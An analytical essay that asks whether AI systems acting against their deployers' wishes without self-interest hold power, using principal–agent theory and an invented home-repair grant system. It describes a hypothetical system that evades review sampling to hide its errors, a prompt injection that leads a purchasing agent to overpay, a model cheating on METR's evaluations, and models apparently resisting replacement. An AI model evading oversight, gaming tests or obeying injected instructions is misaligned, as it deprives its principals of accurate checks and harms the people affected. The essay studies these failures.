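# Whether Agency Slack Without Self-Interest Amounts to Holding Power

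## Delegation, discretion and the question of who holds power

Delegation happens when one party gives another the authority to act on its behalf, as when voters delegate to legislators or a city council delegates to its housing office. Economists and political scientists study these arrangements in principal–agent theory. The principal is the person or body that grants the authority and can take it back, and the agent is whoever receives it. Philosophers also use "agent" for any being that acts on aims and beliefs, so the word becomes ambiguous when a machine does the work. "Delegate" avoids this ambiguity because a delegate can be a person, an organisation or an AI system, and need not have a mind.

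In principal-agent theory, agency slack occurs when delegates do things their principals do not want. The usual explanation is that the delegate has interests of its own, as when a manager wants a large office or an official wants less work. An AI system can also act in unwanted ways, because it misreads a document or because training may have left it with a habit or goal that nobody intended. Neither cause requires the system to want anything for itself, so agency slack can occur without self-interest. If such a system decides matters that affect people, in ways its deployers did not choose and would not approve, does it hold power over those people, or do its deployers still hold that power and use a faulty tool to exercise it?

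This question arose publicly in Albania in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama made Diella, an AI-generated avatar, a "minister" and assigned it to help clean up public procurement. Semini (2025), in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, reported that the avatar said in its address, "I have no personal ambition or interests either," presenting its lack of self-interest as a reason for trust. Opposition lawmakers believed that the government would use the program to hide graft.

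ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that a year later the government had still named nobody as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition had taken that question to the Constitutional Court. Prosecutors were investigating alleged bid-rigging at AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, though nothing suggested that anyone had used Diella's platform for it. The head of the procurement agency described the project as still in development, so there is little reason to think that Diella has decided a tender yet. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports that Rama has also announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. What a system decides and who can check it matter far more than its title or its disclaimer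 of interests.

### The terms of a delegation

The study of international organisations, where a similar dispute has run for decades, offers a useful vocabulary for this question. Some critics describe bodies such as the World Trade Organization as runaway bureaucracies that have escaped the control of the states that created them, while others call the same bodies tools of powerful states. In *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), Hawkins, Lake and colleagues define terms that help in asking which criticism is true of which body.

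They define delegation as "a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent" that empowers the agent to act on the principal's behalf. The grant is limited in time or scope, and the principal must be able to revoke it. Being able to end the arrangement is not enough to make someone a principal. The US Congress can impeach a president, but that power does not make it his principal. It becomes his principal when it authorises him to design environmental regulations on its behalf and keeps the right to withdraw that authority. Similarly, a company that trains an AI system may shape everything the system does, and may be able to switch it off, without being the principal of a city that uses it or of the system in its work for the city. The city is the principal because it granted the authority to decide.

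Discretion is the leeway that a principal deliberately grants by fixing the goal and leaving the steps open. A commander who tells her lieutenant to "take that hill" gives him more discretion than if she orders a frontal assault at noon. Autonomy is the range of independent action the delegate still has once the principal has put all her controls in place (selection of delegates, monitoring and penalties).

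Discretion and autonomy do not always go together. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but by Hawkins and colleagues' account they had little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for specific results. The reverse is probably more worrying for automated decisions. A principal can write strict rules and then never check what the delegate does with them, which leaves the delegate with hardly any discretion but a lot of autonomy.

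Hawkins and colleagues define slack as independent action by the delegate that the principal does not want. Autonomy is only the room to act independently, so a lieutenant who could disobey unnoticed but never does has autonomy and produces no slack. The two main forms of slack they name are shirking, where the delegate makes as little effort as it can, and slippage, where it shifts policy towards its own preferences. Both words suggest a delegate that has something to gain, or at least something it prefers. Büthe's review of the book containing their essay, *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, makes self-interest explicit by restating slack as the agent pursuing "his own interests contrary to the principal's". The original definition is wider because it does not mention interests, and Hawkins and colleagues say that their approach fits altruistic delegates as well as egoistic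 ones.

Agency loss is the principal's total loss from delegating. It includes both the damage from slack and the effort of preventing it, so even a sincere delegate causes some loss. Recent writing on AI applies the idea without assuming self-interest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces losses to objectives that the principal cannot fully specify and to information that the system uses but the principal never sees. Incentive pay, the classic remedy for a self-interested manager, addresses neither problem. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) likewise states that divergence "does not require psychological self-interest".

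### Instrument and holder

An instrument is something through which another party exercises power, and a holder is the party to whom the power belongs. In *Politics*, Aristotle counted people as well as things as instruments. A ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the look-out man, who sees and judges although the power to steer is still the pilot's. (The passage belongs to Aristotle's discussion of slavery, which is a reason to be wary of how easily he classed people as instruments.) He also imagined instruments that would do their work unaided, "obeying or anticipating the will of others". On this description, a loom that weaves by itself is an instrument as long as somebody's will governs the cloth, but not if it weaves cloth nobody ordered.

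Power has two common senses. *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes "power to", the ability to act, from "power over", the ability to get other people to do what they would not otherwise do.

Any working machine has power to do something, so the dispute is about power over people. Abizadeh (2025) notes in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* that many theorists assume social power operates only through intentional actions, and disagrees with them. On their assumption, a system without intentions cannot hold social power. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, allows that AI systems could be either instruments or holders of power, since a group of people might use them to seize power or the systems might seize it themselves.

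*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that certain advanced AI systems have become "de facto centers of power", a fourth kind of societal actor beside people, the state and enterprises. The claim is about how the systems function and does not attribute personhood to them. Part of the evidence is that AI systems now screen job applicants and determine loan approvals with minimal human involvement. That alone does not show that the systems hold power, because a printed table of points can also rank loan applicants with minimal human involvement, and nobody thinks the table has power over them.

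*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026), by contrast, examines chatbots that people treat as companions and argues that the provider holds power over the relationship because it can remake the companion while the interaction formally continues. The argument covers only systems that lack functional independence and cannot resist the provider's intervention. This version of the instrument view therefore depends on what present and foreseeable systems are like, which could change.

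### Three meanings of "without self-interest"

Diella's disclaimer would be equally true of a pair of dice and of a saint, which suggests that it runs different things together.

An aim, in the sense that matters here, is any outcome that a system favours and adjusts its behaviour to reach, whoever benefits. Dice have no aims in this sense, but a thermostat arguably does. Some philosophers would set a much stricter standard and deny that anything can be goal-driven unless it "gives a damn", in John Haugeland's phrase. Bales thinks this challenge should shift one's views but doubts that it is decisive, since weaker ways of being goal-driven may be enough to raise the worries about AI and power.

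A saintly delegate has many aims, none of which concerns her own benefit or survival. If she manages a charity's accounts, she may quietly move money from the opera fund to flood relief. For the opera fund's donors, this is clearly agency slack, even though she gains nothing. Her selflessness doesn't protect them, and it may make her harder to deter because there is no private gain to take away.

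Thomas Kelly, as summarised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A coin can be biased in this sense, so bias does not require an aim. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) applies something close to this idea to shopping assistants. It uses the term "adversarial delegation" for cases where an assistant recommends more expensive products to users it infers to be wealthy, even when they ask it not to. The definition does not assume that the assistant has intentions. It treats the assistant as a function from context and prices to recommendations, and depends only on the pattern in those recommendations.

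An observer can often tell a bias from an aim by changing the circumstances. A system with an aim changes its behaviour when the old behaviour stops producing the outcome it aims at, while a biased coin goes on favouring heads.

### Ten thousand repair grants

This matters to public bodies because some of their hardest decisions require ranking people by need. Homelessness services in the United States, for instance, put the most vulnerable households first and leave caseworkers discretion in applying that rule. *Street-Level AI* (2025) reports tests of large language models on this kind of judgement and raises serious doubts about whether such systems should replace caseworkers. A simpler, invented case separates the issues better than a real one can.

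A city gives grants for home repairs and wants the money to go to the homes in worst repair. It receives 10,000 applications a year and lets an AI system decide them. The city has not laid down how to weigh a leaking roof against dangerous wiring, so the system has discretion. Staff draw 200 of the closed files at random and check the decisions. The other 9,800 go out unchecked, and they account for most of the system's autonomy. Now imagine three versions of the system, each of which wrongly refuses 300 applicants. (Wrong approvals would complicate the sums without changing the argument, so assume there are none.)

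Version A misreads applications at random. The 300 have nothing in common except bad luck.

Training has biased Version B towards well-written applications. All 300 wrong refusals fall among the 1,000 badly written applications, so a household in that group whose home deserves a grant runs a serious risk of being refused because of how its application is written. Nobody at the city wanted this. Version B is biased but has no evident aim, since it would go on marking down clumsy sentences even if the staff changed their checks.

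Version C aims to keep the number of reversed decisions low. It has found that marking contested files as "awaiting documents" keeps them out of the pile that staff sample. If staff began sampling those files too, version C would look for another way to keep them out of view. It therefore has an aim, but the aim concerns a number in the city's records, and the system need not benefit from achieving it.

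Under A or B, the number of wrong decisions that the staff should expect to find is

$$200 \times \frac{300}{10{,}000} = 6.$$

The count is the same for both, so staff who only count errors cannot tell a random fault from a systematic one. They could tell by sorting the files by how well they are written. About 20 of the 200 sampled applications should be badly written. Under B all six errors would be in that group, while under A they would be scattered across the sample, with fewer than one on average in that group.

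Under C the staff find fewer wrong refusals. Suppose that 200 of the 300 are among the files "awaiting documents". The closed pile then holds about 100 wrong refusals in roughly 9,800 files, and the expected count in the sample falls to about two. The city would read this as an improvement and would struggle to discover otherwise, because under A or B chance alone brings the count down to two or lower about one year in seventeen. A count of zero would be much more suspicious, since under A or B it should occur less than once in 400 years.

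In the final case, a human clerk replaces the system and refuses 300 people to save himself work. The thick files take an afternoon each, so he rejects some of them unread. He is clearly shirking, and unless he also tampers with the sample, the staff should again find about six wrong decisions.

Most people would say that the clerk had power over the applicants and abused it, although his authority came from the city and the city could withdraw it. With version A, neither a person nor the system decided that these 300 households should lose, so it seems natural to say that the city used its own power badly, through a defective tool. That description fits version B less well, because the same people lose every year to a preference that nobody in the city government holds. One can still answer that the city chose the system and could have sorted the files but did not, so both the power and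 the fault are the city's. Version C acts much as an official protecting his record would, although it has no career to protect, and it weakens the check that would let the city find out.

The four cases are hard for the applicant to tell apart, since each involves a home in bad repair, a refusal, and at most a 2% chance that anyone will look at it again. Anyone who says that the clerk held power and version A did not must therefore point to something other than the refusals. The difference may be that the clerk wanted something out of them. But if power depends on how far a delegate can go before the principal notices, version C has more of it than the clerk does.

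## Whether agency slack needs a self-interested agent

Economists can easily explain why a clerk rejects thick files unread. He wants a free afternoon, and the city wants the files read. This explanation does not fit a system that misreads files at random well, because the system has no interest in free time. Whether its errors still count as agency slack depends on where principal–agent theory relies on the delegate's interests, and the standard models are explicit enough for us to check this.

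### What delegation costs

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), the usual reference point, is about company managers and shareholders, and it divides the cost of delegating into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and controlling the delegate, including budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as inspections. Bonding costs are what the delegate spends to reassure the principal, as when managers hire independent auditors to check their own accounts. Residual loss is what the principal still loses because the delegate's decisions are not the ones that would have served the principal best.

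Jensen and Meckling assume self-interest. If both parties are "utility maximizers", they wrote, there is good reason to believe that the delegate will not always act in the principal's best interests. This assumption explains why residual loss should be common, but they define the loss by a gap between decisions, without mentioning motive.

Later summaries tend to blur this. TheoryHub's *Agency Costs*, an online reference page, credits the 1976 paper with a residual loss "due to divergence of interests between principal and agent". The slip is understandable because, according to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), Jensen was driven by the idea that individuals pursue their own objectives and so have conflicting interests, which organisations must manage. But the wording determines whether the theory covers machines. Version A of the grant system, which misreads applications at random,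 causes residual loss under the 1976 definition every time it wrongly refuses a household, but causes none under TheoryHub's.

Jensen and Meckling also defined an agency relationship as a contract between persons, which, read literally, excludes software. But they were not very strict about this boundary, since they remarked that agency costs arise in any cooperative effort, including the writing of their own paper.

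*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* carries the accounting over to AI systems on the assumption that they have no interests at all. Monitoring becomes human review of the system's actions, and bonding becomes a set of built-in constraints (which somebody else must build, since the system has no wish to reassure anyone). Let $a$ be the share of actions that the system takes without review, $c$ the cost of reviewing one action, $h$ the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and $\beta$ a measure of how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is

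$$T(a) = c(1-a) + ha(1+\beta a).$$

The $c(1-a)$ term is monitoring cost and the rest is residual loss. When $h$ is smaller than $c$, total cost is lowest when a share $a^* = (c-h)/(2\beta h)$ goes unreviewed, up to a maximum of 1. With $\beta = 1.5$, that share is about 78% when the harm is 30% of the cost of a review, and about 8% when the harm is 80% of it. Once the harm is as large as the cost of a review, the principal should review everything. These numbers are illustrative, and according to the book, nobody has estimated the parameters in a real deployment. Still, the formula describes a real choice between watching a delegate and putting up with its mistakes, and no term in it refers to anything the delegate wants.

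### Where pay does its work

The delegate's wants matter a great deal in models of hidden effort. Suppose that a task is worth 100 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds 80% of the time if the delegate makes an effort and 40% of the time otherwise. Effort costs the delegate 10, in tiredness or lost evenings. The principal sees the outcome but not the effort, and she cannot fine the delegate for failing. All she can do is offer a payment $w$ for success. The delegate will make the effort only if

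$$0.8w - 10 \geq 0.4w, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w \geq 25.$$

At $w = 25$ the delegate receives 20 on average. Half of that covers the cost of the effort, and the other 10 is an agency rent, a gain beyond the minimum needed to get the task done. The principal keeps 60 on average, compared with 40 if she paid nothing and accepted the lack of effort. If she could see the effort, she would pay 10 for it and keep 70.

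The delegate earns the rent only if effort is a burden to it, it can hide a lack of effort, and it has no money that the principal could take. A delegate with savings could buy the job for 10 in advance, and the rent would vanish.

If the cost of effort is zero, the condition becomes $0.8w \geq 0.4w$, which holds for any payment, including none. The principal then doesn't need to offer incentive pay and keeps the whole 80. If the delegate still succeeds only 40% of the time, the principal has to look for a cause other than a preference for rest, and a bonus will not remove it.

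Incentives can matter even for an AI system that never tires, because it may still have to give something up to do its task. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that divides a fixed capacity between useful services and an unauthorised task. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and a proxy score that it earns from the unauthorised task. A software agent, for example, might use its computing capacity to pass performance evaluations without delivering the intended software. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) links such proxies to older economic models, in which rewarding what the principal can measure draws the delegate away from what she wants.

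Suppose that, in the hidden-effort example, a system gives up proxy score worth 10 on its own scale by doing its proper task, and that it counts the principal's gains at some weight $\lambda$. It will do the proper task if $0.4 \times 100\lambda \geq 10$, so $\lambda$ must be at least 0.25. The system must therefore give a success worth 100 as much weight as the human delegate gives a payment of 25. The incentive condition is the same as before, but nobody pays the system, so the principal keeps all 80 and there is no rent, at least in money.

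Such a system can also respond to circumstances much as an employee would. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* models the risk of a general loss that would reduce business income but not the value of the proxy score. As that loss becomes more likely, useful work becomes less attractive to the agent, and it diverts more of its capacity. The agent needs no stake in its own survival for this to happen, only two aims and a limited capacity to divide between them.

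This helps with a disagreement about whether to aim incentives at AI systems directly. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will have to give incentives to AI agents as well as to the people who use them. It assumes that the agents have goals and will pursue them in ways their human principals cannot predict. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that an AI agent faces no real consequences for breaking an organisation's standards of conduct. Both could be right about different systems. A penalty can work on a system only if it affects something the system aims at, so it might work on version C, which tries to keep its count of reversed decisions low, but it would have no effect on version A.

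### Delegation without pay

Many principals cannot pay by results. A city council, for example, limits what its housing office may decide instead of giving it a bonus for each well-judged grant. Bengt Holmström began the economic study of this kind of delegation, and Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek later worked out conditions under which simple limits are the best a principal can do.

Let the right decision $\theta$ be a number between 0 and 1, such as a score for how urgently a house needs repair. The delegate can see something of $\theta$, while the principal knows only that every value in the range is equally likely. The delegate chooses a score $d$, which may run a little outside the range, and the principal's loss is the square of the gap. On average,

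$$E[(d-\theta)^2] = b^2 + \sigma^2,$$

where $b$ is the delegate's average error, or bias, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its errors around that average.

A delegate that always scores 0.1 too high gives the principal a loss of $0.1^2 = 0.01$. A delegate that is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal chance has no bias and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the loss is also 0.01. Either delegate is much better than none, since the principal's best choice alone would be to score every house 0.5, at an average loss of about 0.083.

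The losses are equal, but remedies affect them differently. The table gives the average loss for three delegates. One errs at random, one always adds 0.1, and one aims for a final score 0.1 above the right one and adjusts its behaviour to get it.

| Remedy | Random error | Fixed habit | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Average four independent decisions | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
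| Cap scores at 0.9 | 0.0093 | 0.0087 | 0.0087 |
| Subtract 0.1 from every score | 0.0200 | 0 | 0.0100 |

Averaging works on random error because the mistakes partly cancel. It does nothing when all four decisions lean the same way. (Four copies of one AI system may well share some of their mistakes, in which case averaging helps less. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the loss falls only to about 0.0063.)

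The cap matters only when the right score is above 0.8. The upward-biased delegate then has to give 0.9, which is too high or too low by at most 0.1. The average loss is $0.8 \times 0.01$ from the uncapped cases plus about 0.0007 from the capped ones. No other cap gives a lower average loss when the bias is 0.1. The cap also slightly reduces the loss from random error, because it lowers some of the scores that come out too high.

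The bottom row of the table is the most informative. If the principal knows that the delegate adds 0.1, she can subtract 0.1 from every score. This cures the habit completely. It fails against the aim, because a delegate that learns of the subtraction will start adding 0.2, and the final score ends up 0.1 too high again. (With the random delegate, the correction merely introduces a bias that was not there.)

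The model does not require a selfish delegate. The arithmetic is the same whether the delegate aims too high because it takes a commission or because it feels sorry for people with leaking roofs. Limits such as the cap are worth studying only if the delegate would undo a simple correction, and having an aim is enough to make it do so. The losses in the top row can occur even if the delegate has no aim.

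### Shirking, slippage and plain error

The terms from political science fit these cases less neatly than the arithmetic does. The two forms of slack that Hawkins and colleagues named are shirking, which concerns effort, and slippage, which concerns the delegate's own preferences. A random misreading is neither. Version B, which marks down badly written applications, is also hard to classify unless a habit counts as a preference. Version C comes closest to slippage, since it moves outcomes towards something it favours.

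Hawkins and colleagues called shirking and slippage the "primary" forms of agency slack, so their definition leaves room for others. Yet right after allowing for altruistic delegates, they wrote that principal–agent theories share a concern with how principals control "possible opportunism by agents", which is an odd way to describe a delegate who misreads its instructions. The framework may be neutral about motives, but the people who use it mostly have an opportunistic delegate in mind. In *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, Cortell and Peterson complained that earlier work in the same tradition simply assumes that the delegate's preferences will conflict with the principal's.

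Slack can be studied empirically without settling the question of motive. Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, studied sixteen United Nations institutions. Because slack is hard to observe directly, they inferred it mainly from whether member states hired someone to evaluate an organisation, set up a committee to monitor it, cut its budget or reduced its staff. They found that slack resulted when staffing rules favoured the organisation and it had either wide access to third parties or both extensive authority and a vague mandate. All of these conditions concern how the delegation works rather than what the officials wanted.

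States may cut a budget for unrelated reasons, as Heldt and colleagues acknowledge, and some slack may have gone unpunished so far. The method would also miss a delegate that hides its slack well, a weakness that matters for machines. By this measure, version C might look like the best behaved of the three grant systems.

### Honest delegates who still go wrong

Human delegates can also produce slack without selfishness, and management scholars noticed this long before anyone applied the theory to AI. In *The principal's other problems*, Hendry (2002) assumed that delegates are honest and dutiful and asked what remained of agency theory. His subtitle names two sources of trouble, "honest incompetence" and the specification of objectives. He found that, with one exception, the new assumptions led to essentially the same predictions as the standard theory. This weakens the case for treating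 the success of those predictions as evidence that people are self-seeking.

The hidden-effort example shows why the difference can still matter in practice. A delegate succeeds only 40% of the time, and the principal cannot tell whether he is shirking or doing his best. If he is shirking, a bonus of 25 raises his success rate to 80% and leaves her with 60. If he is incompetent, the bonus does not raise his success rate, and she keeps 30 instead of 40. The bonus is therefore worth offering only if the chance that he is shirking is at least one in three. Below that, she would do better to train or replace him.

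Stewardship theory, which Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson set out in 1997, goes further and drops the presumption of conflict. As *What's Wrong with Agency Theory?* summarises the view, managers are stewards whose motives align closely with their principals' objectives. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) makes a similar point about professionals. Nobody pays doctors, architects or professors by the piece, because nobody can measure the quality of such complex work precisely, so their principals rely heavily on internalised standards and professional pride. A steward solves the hidden-effort problem without a bonus, provided she cares about the principal's success at least as much as she would about 25 of her own.

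Her good motives do not solve the other problem. If she misjudges the urgency of repairs by 0.1 in either direction, the principal still loses 0.01. Devotion can also cause a bias if the steward is more committed to a purpose than the principal is.

Cortell and Peterson describe something like this at the World Health Organization. Before the SARS epidemic, the organisation did not issue travel warnings and had no authority to enter a country to check whether its government was following established disease-control practices. The organisation's own medical professionals initiated the changes to both. Cortell and Peterson trace the staff's preferences to their professional training and to a sense of serving the world's public health as well as the states that fund them. In this account, staff still want their organisation to survive, but they understand survival as advancing its mandate. They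 also needed the support of some member states, so they did not simply escape control. Whether this was slack at all depends on which governments' wishes count, since the principal was a group of governments that did not all want the same thing.

Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore had already argued in 1999 that international organisations can go wrong because of their own culture. The general rules that make a bureaucracy effective can also make its staff so attached to the rules that they neglect the mission. This is more unsettling than the health officials' excessive zeal, because the principal loses and no one's purpose is served. For example, an official with no thought of personal advantage may spend thirty years correctly applying a form to people it was never meant for.

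### When the delegate has nothing to gain

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an invented example of slack that an AI system might produce. A manufacturer authorises a software agent to reorder supplies, up to 50,000 rupees an order. One vendor's catalogue page contains text instructing readers to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and buys from that vendor forty times, at 20% above the market price, before the monthly review. If every order were at the limit, the manufacturer would have overpaid by about 333,000 rupees. The overpayment goes to the vendor and the agent gets none of it, so the slack may well depend on the vendor's self-interest, but not on the agent's.

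A human buyer would probably have found the instruction odd. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that AI systems tend to interpret tasks in ways a human employee never would, especially where the task leaves an assumption unstated. It never occurred to anyone at the manufacturer to tell its agent to ignore orders from catalogue pages.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar hold the more traditional view that agency loss requires a conflict of goals. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), they consider systems in which a supervising AI agent assigns parts of a task to others. The supervisor cannot see everything its subordinates see, but the three consider this harmless as long as the subordinates report truthfully and their incentives align with the supervisor's. They think it becomes harmful when the subordinates acquire goals of their own,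 and they cite experiments in which models appear to act to avoid replacement. They illustrate the problem with a gold miner whose employer cannot observe how hard he digs. Offering him a bonus for finding gold raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

They may be right that AI systems sometimes resemble the miner, but their claim that unequal information is harmless when incentives align is too strong. The random delegate in the table has no conflicting goal and reports its honest judgement, yet the principal still loses 0.01. If she could see the right score, she could correct each mistake, so the loss does come from delegating a decision she cannot check. These losses also add up along a chain of delegates. By the arithmetic in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, if each handover has a 97% chance of preserving the principal's intent, five handovers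 have about a 14% chance of losing it.

A critic can fairly reply that this is too broad. If every disappointing result is an agency loss, then a jammed printer produces one, and the term means only that something went wrong. Hawkins and colleagues gave a similar warning about "delegation". They wrote that if anyone who can affect another's payoffs counts as that person's principal, almost any strategic interaction qualifies as delegation, and it becomes much harder to deduce falsifiable hypotheses.

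*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* tries to separate agency loss from ordinary failure. If a system fails within its mandate because it lacks a capability or meets an unexpected disturbance, that is not agency loss. The loss arises only when the conditions of delegation contribute to the failure, for instance when the system misinterprets its mandate. The distinction is sensible, but the paper's formula does not reflect it. The formula subtracts the value of the behaviour the system chose from the value of the best behaviour within its authority, both judged by the mandate. A plain misreading that leads to a worse choice would therefore count as a loss like any other.

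It is better to draw the line by whether the principal can see and correct the mistake. When a printer jams, the person who needs the page sees the jam and clears it. Version A's wrong refusals go out among 9,800 files that nobody at the city reads, and they do damage because the city delegated the reading. Slack in this sense includes some errors but not every failure. The theory also still makes predictions that could turn out false. Closer monitoring should reduce the loss from all three versions of the grant system, except for whatever version C can still hide. Paying or penalising the system should change nothing unless doing so affects an aim the system has. A flat correction should work on a habit but eventually fail against an aim.

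The drawback is that "slack" is no longer an accusation. If honest and selfish delegates behave as much alike as Hendry thought, the clerk's 300 refusals were not enough to show that he acted out of self-interest. The city would also have had to find out that he had not opened the files.

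## Errors, learned proxies and emergent goals as sources of slack

A manager who suspects a clerk of rejecting files unread can watch him work or ask a colleague. Checking on a trained AI system is harder. Although its developers can see every number inside it, they cannot interpret most of them as reasons for what it does. People usually have to infer why a system went wrong from how it behaves in different circumstances, and it helps to know which faults training can produce.

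### How training produces each fault

Developers start with a program that contains many adjustable numbers. They give it examples or tasks, score its answers, and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely, repeating this a huge number of times. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that human delegates bring their own values to a job, whereas an AI system has only the objective its makers programmed, and that nobody can write such an objective completely and correctly.

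Some errors remain when training ends because the examples never cover every case. If the system picks its answers partly by chance, it may approve a file one day and refuse it the next. Other errors depend on the input. For example, a photograph scanned upside down may mislead the system every time it reads that file. Such errors are not random for the household concerned, but they are scattered across thousands of files because anyone's application can contain an upside-down photograph. Version A of the grant system has errors like these.

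A learned proxy begins as a correlation. Suppose the city trains its system to reproduce 2,000 past decisions by experienced caseworkers, half of them approvals. The writing was clear in 900 of the approved applications and only 100 of the refused ones, because a charity used to help the worst-housed families fill in the form. A rule that approves clear writing agrees with the caseworkers 90% of the time. The photographs of the damage are often blurred, and a rule that relies on them agrees only 85% of the time. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, the most accurate combination follows the writing whenever they disagree. Training rewards accuracy, so the system learns to ignore the damage.

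Then the charity closes. If clear writing no longer has anything to do with need, the system's accuracy falls to 50% without any change inside the system, although judging by the photographs would still have been 85% accurate. Version B, which marks down badly written applications, has a milder form of this fault. By 2022, researchers were studying the same effect in game-playing agents and calling it "goal misgeneralisation". They trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far end, and when they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far end.

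A goal can emerge when developers train a system on long tasks and score only the result. Because the obstacles vary from task to task, a fixed sequence of steps scores badly, and training favours whatever makes the system try something else when a step fails. But the result the system learns to reach may differ from the one its developers had in mind. Suppose the city scored version C by the share of its decisions that survived review. While staff reviewed every training file, the system could avoid reversals only by deciding correctly. Once it is in use and staff review only 200 files in 10,000, it can avoid reversals more easily, because staff will not catch its errors in the other 9,800.

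### Three tests on the grant system

The staff can tell these faults apart without looking inside the system by experimenting on a wrongly refused application. If 6,000 of the 10,000 applicants deserve a grant, version A wrongly refuses 5% of them. The staff can submit 20 copies of the application with new names, fresh scans and the paragraphs in a different order. They can also change the suspected proxy while keeping the applicant's merits the same, which for version B means rewriting the same facts in clear prose. Finally, they can block version C's usual way of avoiding review by sampling the files "awaiting documents".

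| What the staff do | Version A (error) | Version B (proxy) | Version C (aim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit 20 altered copies | Refuses about one | Refuses nearly all | Marks nearly all "awaiting documents" |
| Rewrite the copies in clear prose | Refuses about one | Approves nearly all | Marks nearly all "awaiting documents" |
| Sample the "awaiting documents" pile | No change | No change | Finds another way to avoid review |

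Three copies may be enough to rule out version A, which would refuse all three only about once in 8,000 attempts if its errors are independent. The alterations matter because version A could refuse all 20 of a set of identical copies with the same upside-down photograph, which would make it look biased against the household.

Rewriting the prose does not expose version C's proxy, which is the number of reversed decisions. A tester who changes the setting can expose only the proxies she has thought of. Blocking the route can mislead in a different way, because a system that has an aim may not be clever enough to find another route and would then look like a system with a habit.

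### When the proxy and the goal separate

The experiments behind *Et Tu, Brute?* come close to the rewriting test, on a much larger scale. In 325,000 runs, *Et Tu, Brute?* tested 13 AI models as personal assistants that recommended flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes from fixed lists of 200 options. The 32 invented users covered every combination of five two-way traits, among them wealth, employment and health, and all had the same name. The measure was the gap

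$$\Delta = E[\text{price} \mid \text{wealthy}] - E[\text{price} \mid \text{poor}]$$

between the average prices of the options that the assistant recommended to wealthy and poor users who had made the same request. Eight of the 13 models recommended dearer options to wealthier users in every category that gave usable results. Claude Opus 4.8, made by the AI company Anthropic, had the largest overall effect, with a gap of $198 for flights.

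This alone does not show slack, since people with more money may want better seats. The clearer evidence comes from users who asked for the cheapest flight. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to the wealthy ones and $128 to the poor ones, a gap of $208, compared with about $20 for both Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5. So the model with the largest effect overall mostly followed the user's goal once it was stated, while Gemini kept adjusting its recommendations to apparent ability to pay. One explanation the paper offers is that a model may take "cheapest" to mean cheapest relative to what the user can comfortably afford, which would be a very systematic misreading.

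When the experiments hid financial details from the assistants, flight gaps of between $92 and $198 shrank to between −$1 and $17. Blocking other traits usually left the gap in place and sometimes widened it. Without access to employment details, GPT-5.5's gap for insurance rose from $122 to $171 a month. A fixed formula could produce this effect, although *Et Tu, Brute?* uses the word "workarounds" here, which suggests a system looking for another route. If a system averages a strong sign of wealth, worth 10, with a weak one, worth 4, it gets 7. If the weak sign is hidden, it gets 10. The wider gap therefore doesn't require an aim, and the near-disappearance of the gap without financial data suggests that there was none, because a system aiming to charge the rich more could still have used employment and neighbourhood.

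The users were invented and each made only one request, so the effect could be quite different in size in ordinary use. But the result is a good example of slack from a learned proxy. The assistant gains nothing from the more expensive ticket, and the user who asked for the cheapest one pays more.

### When the score and the work separate

Testing an AI's ability is a kind of delegation, because the tester asks for a piece of work and checks it by a score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had trouble measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. A time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses strategies that the task forbids. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of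 any public model METR had tested with the same software setup, and in one task it extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer.

METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of these figures as robust.

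A principal who looked only at the scores would see the 270-hour model and make the same mistake as the city when it counts fewer wrong refusals in version C's sample. She cannot tell from the figures whether Sol has learned a habit of looking for bugs or aims at a high score. METR notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks may also affect how often models cheat.

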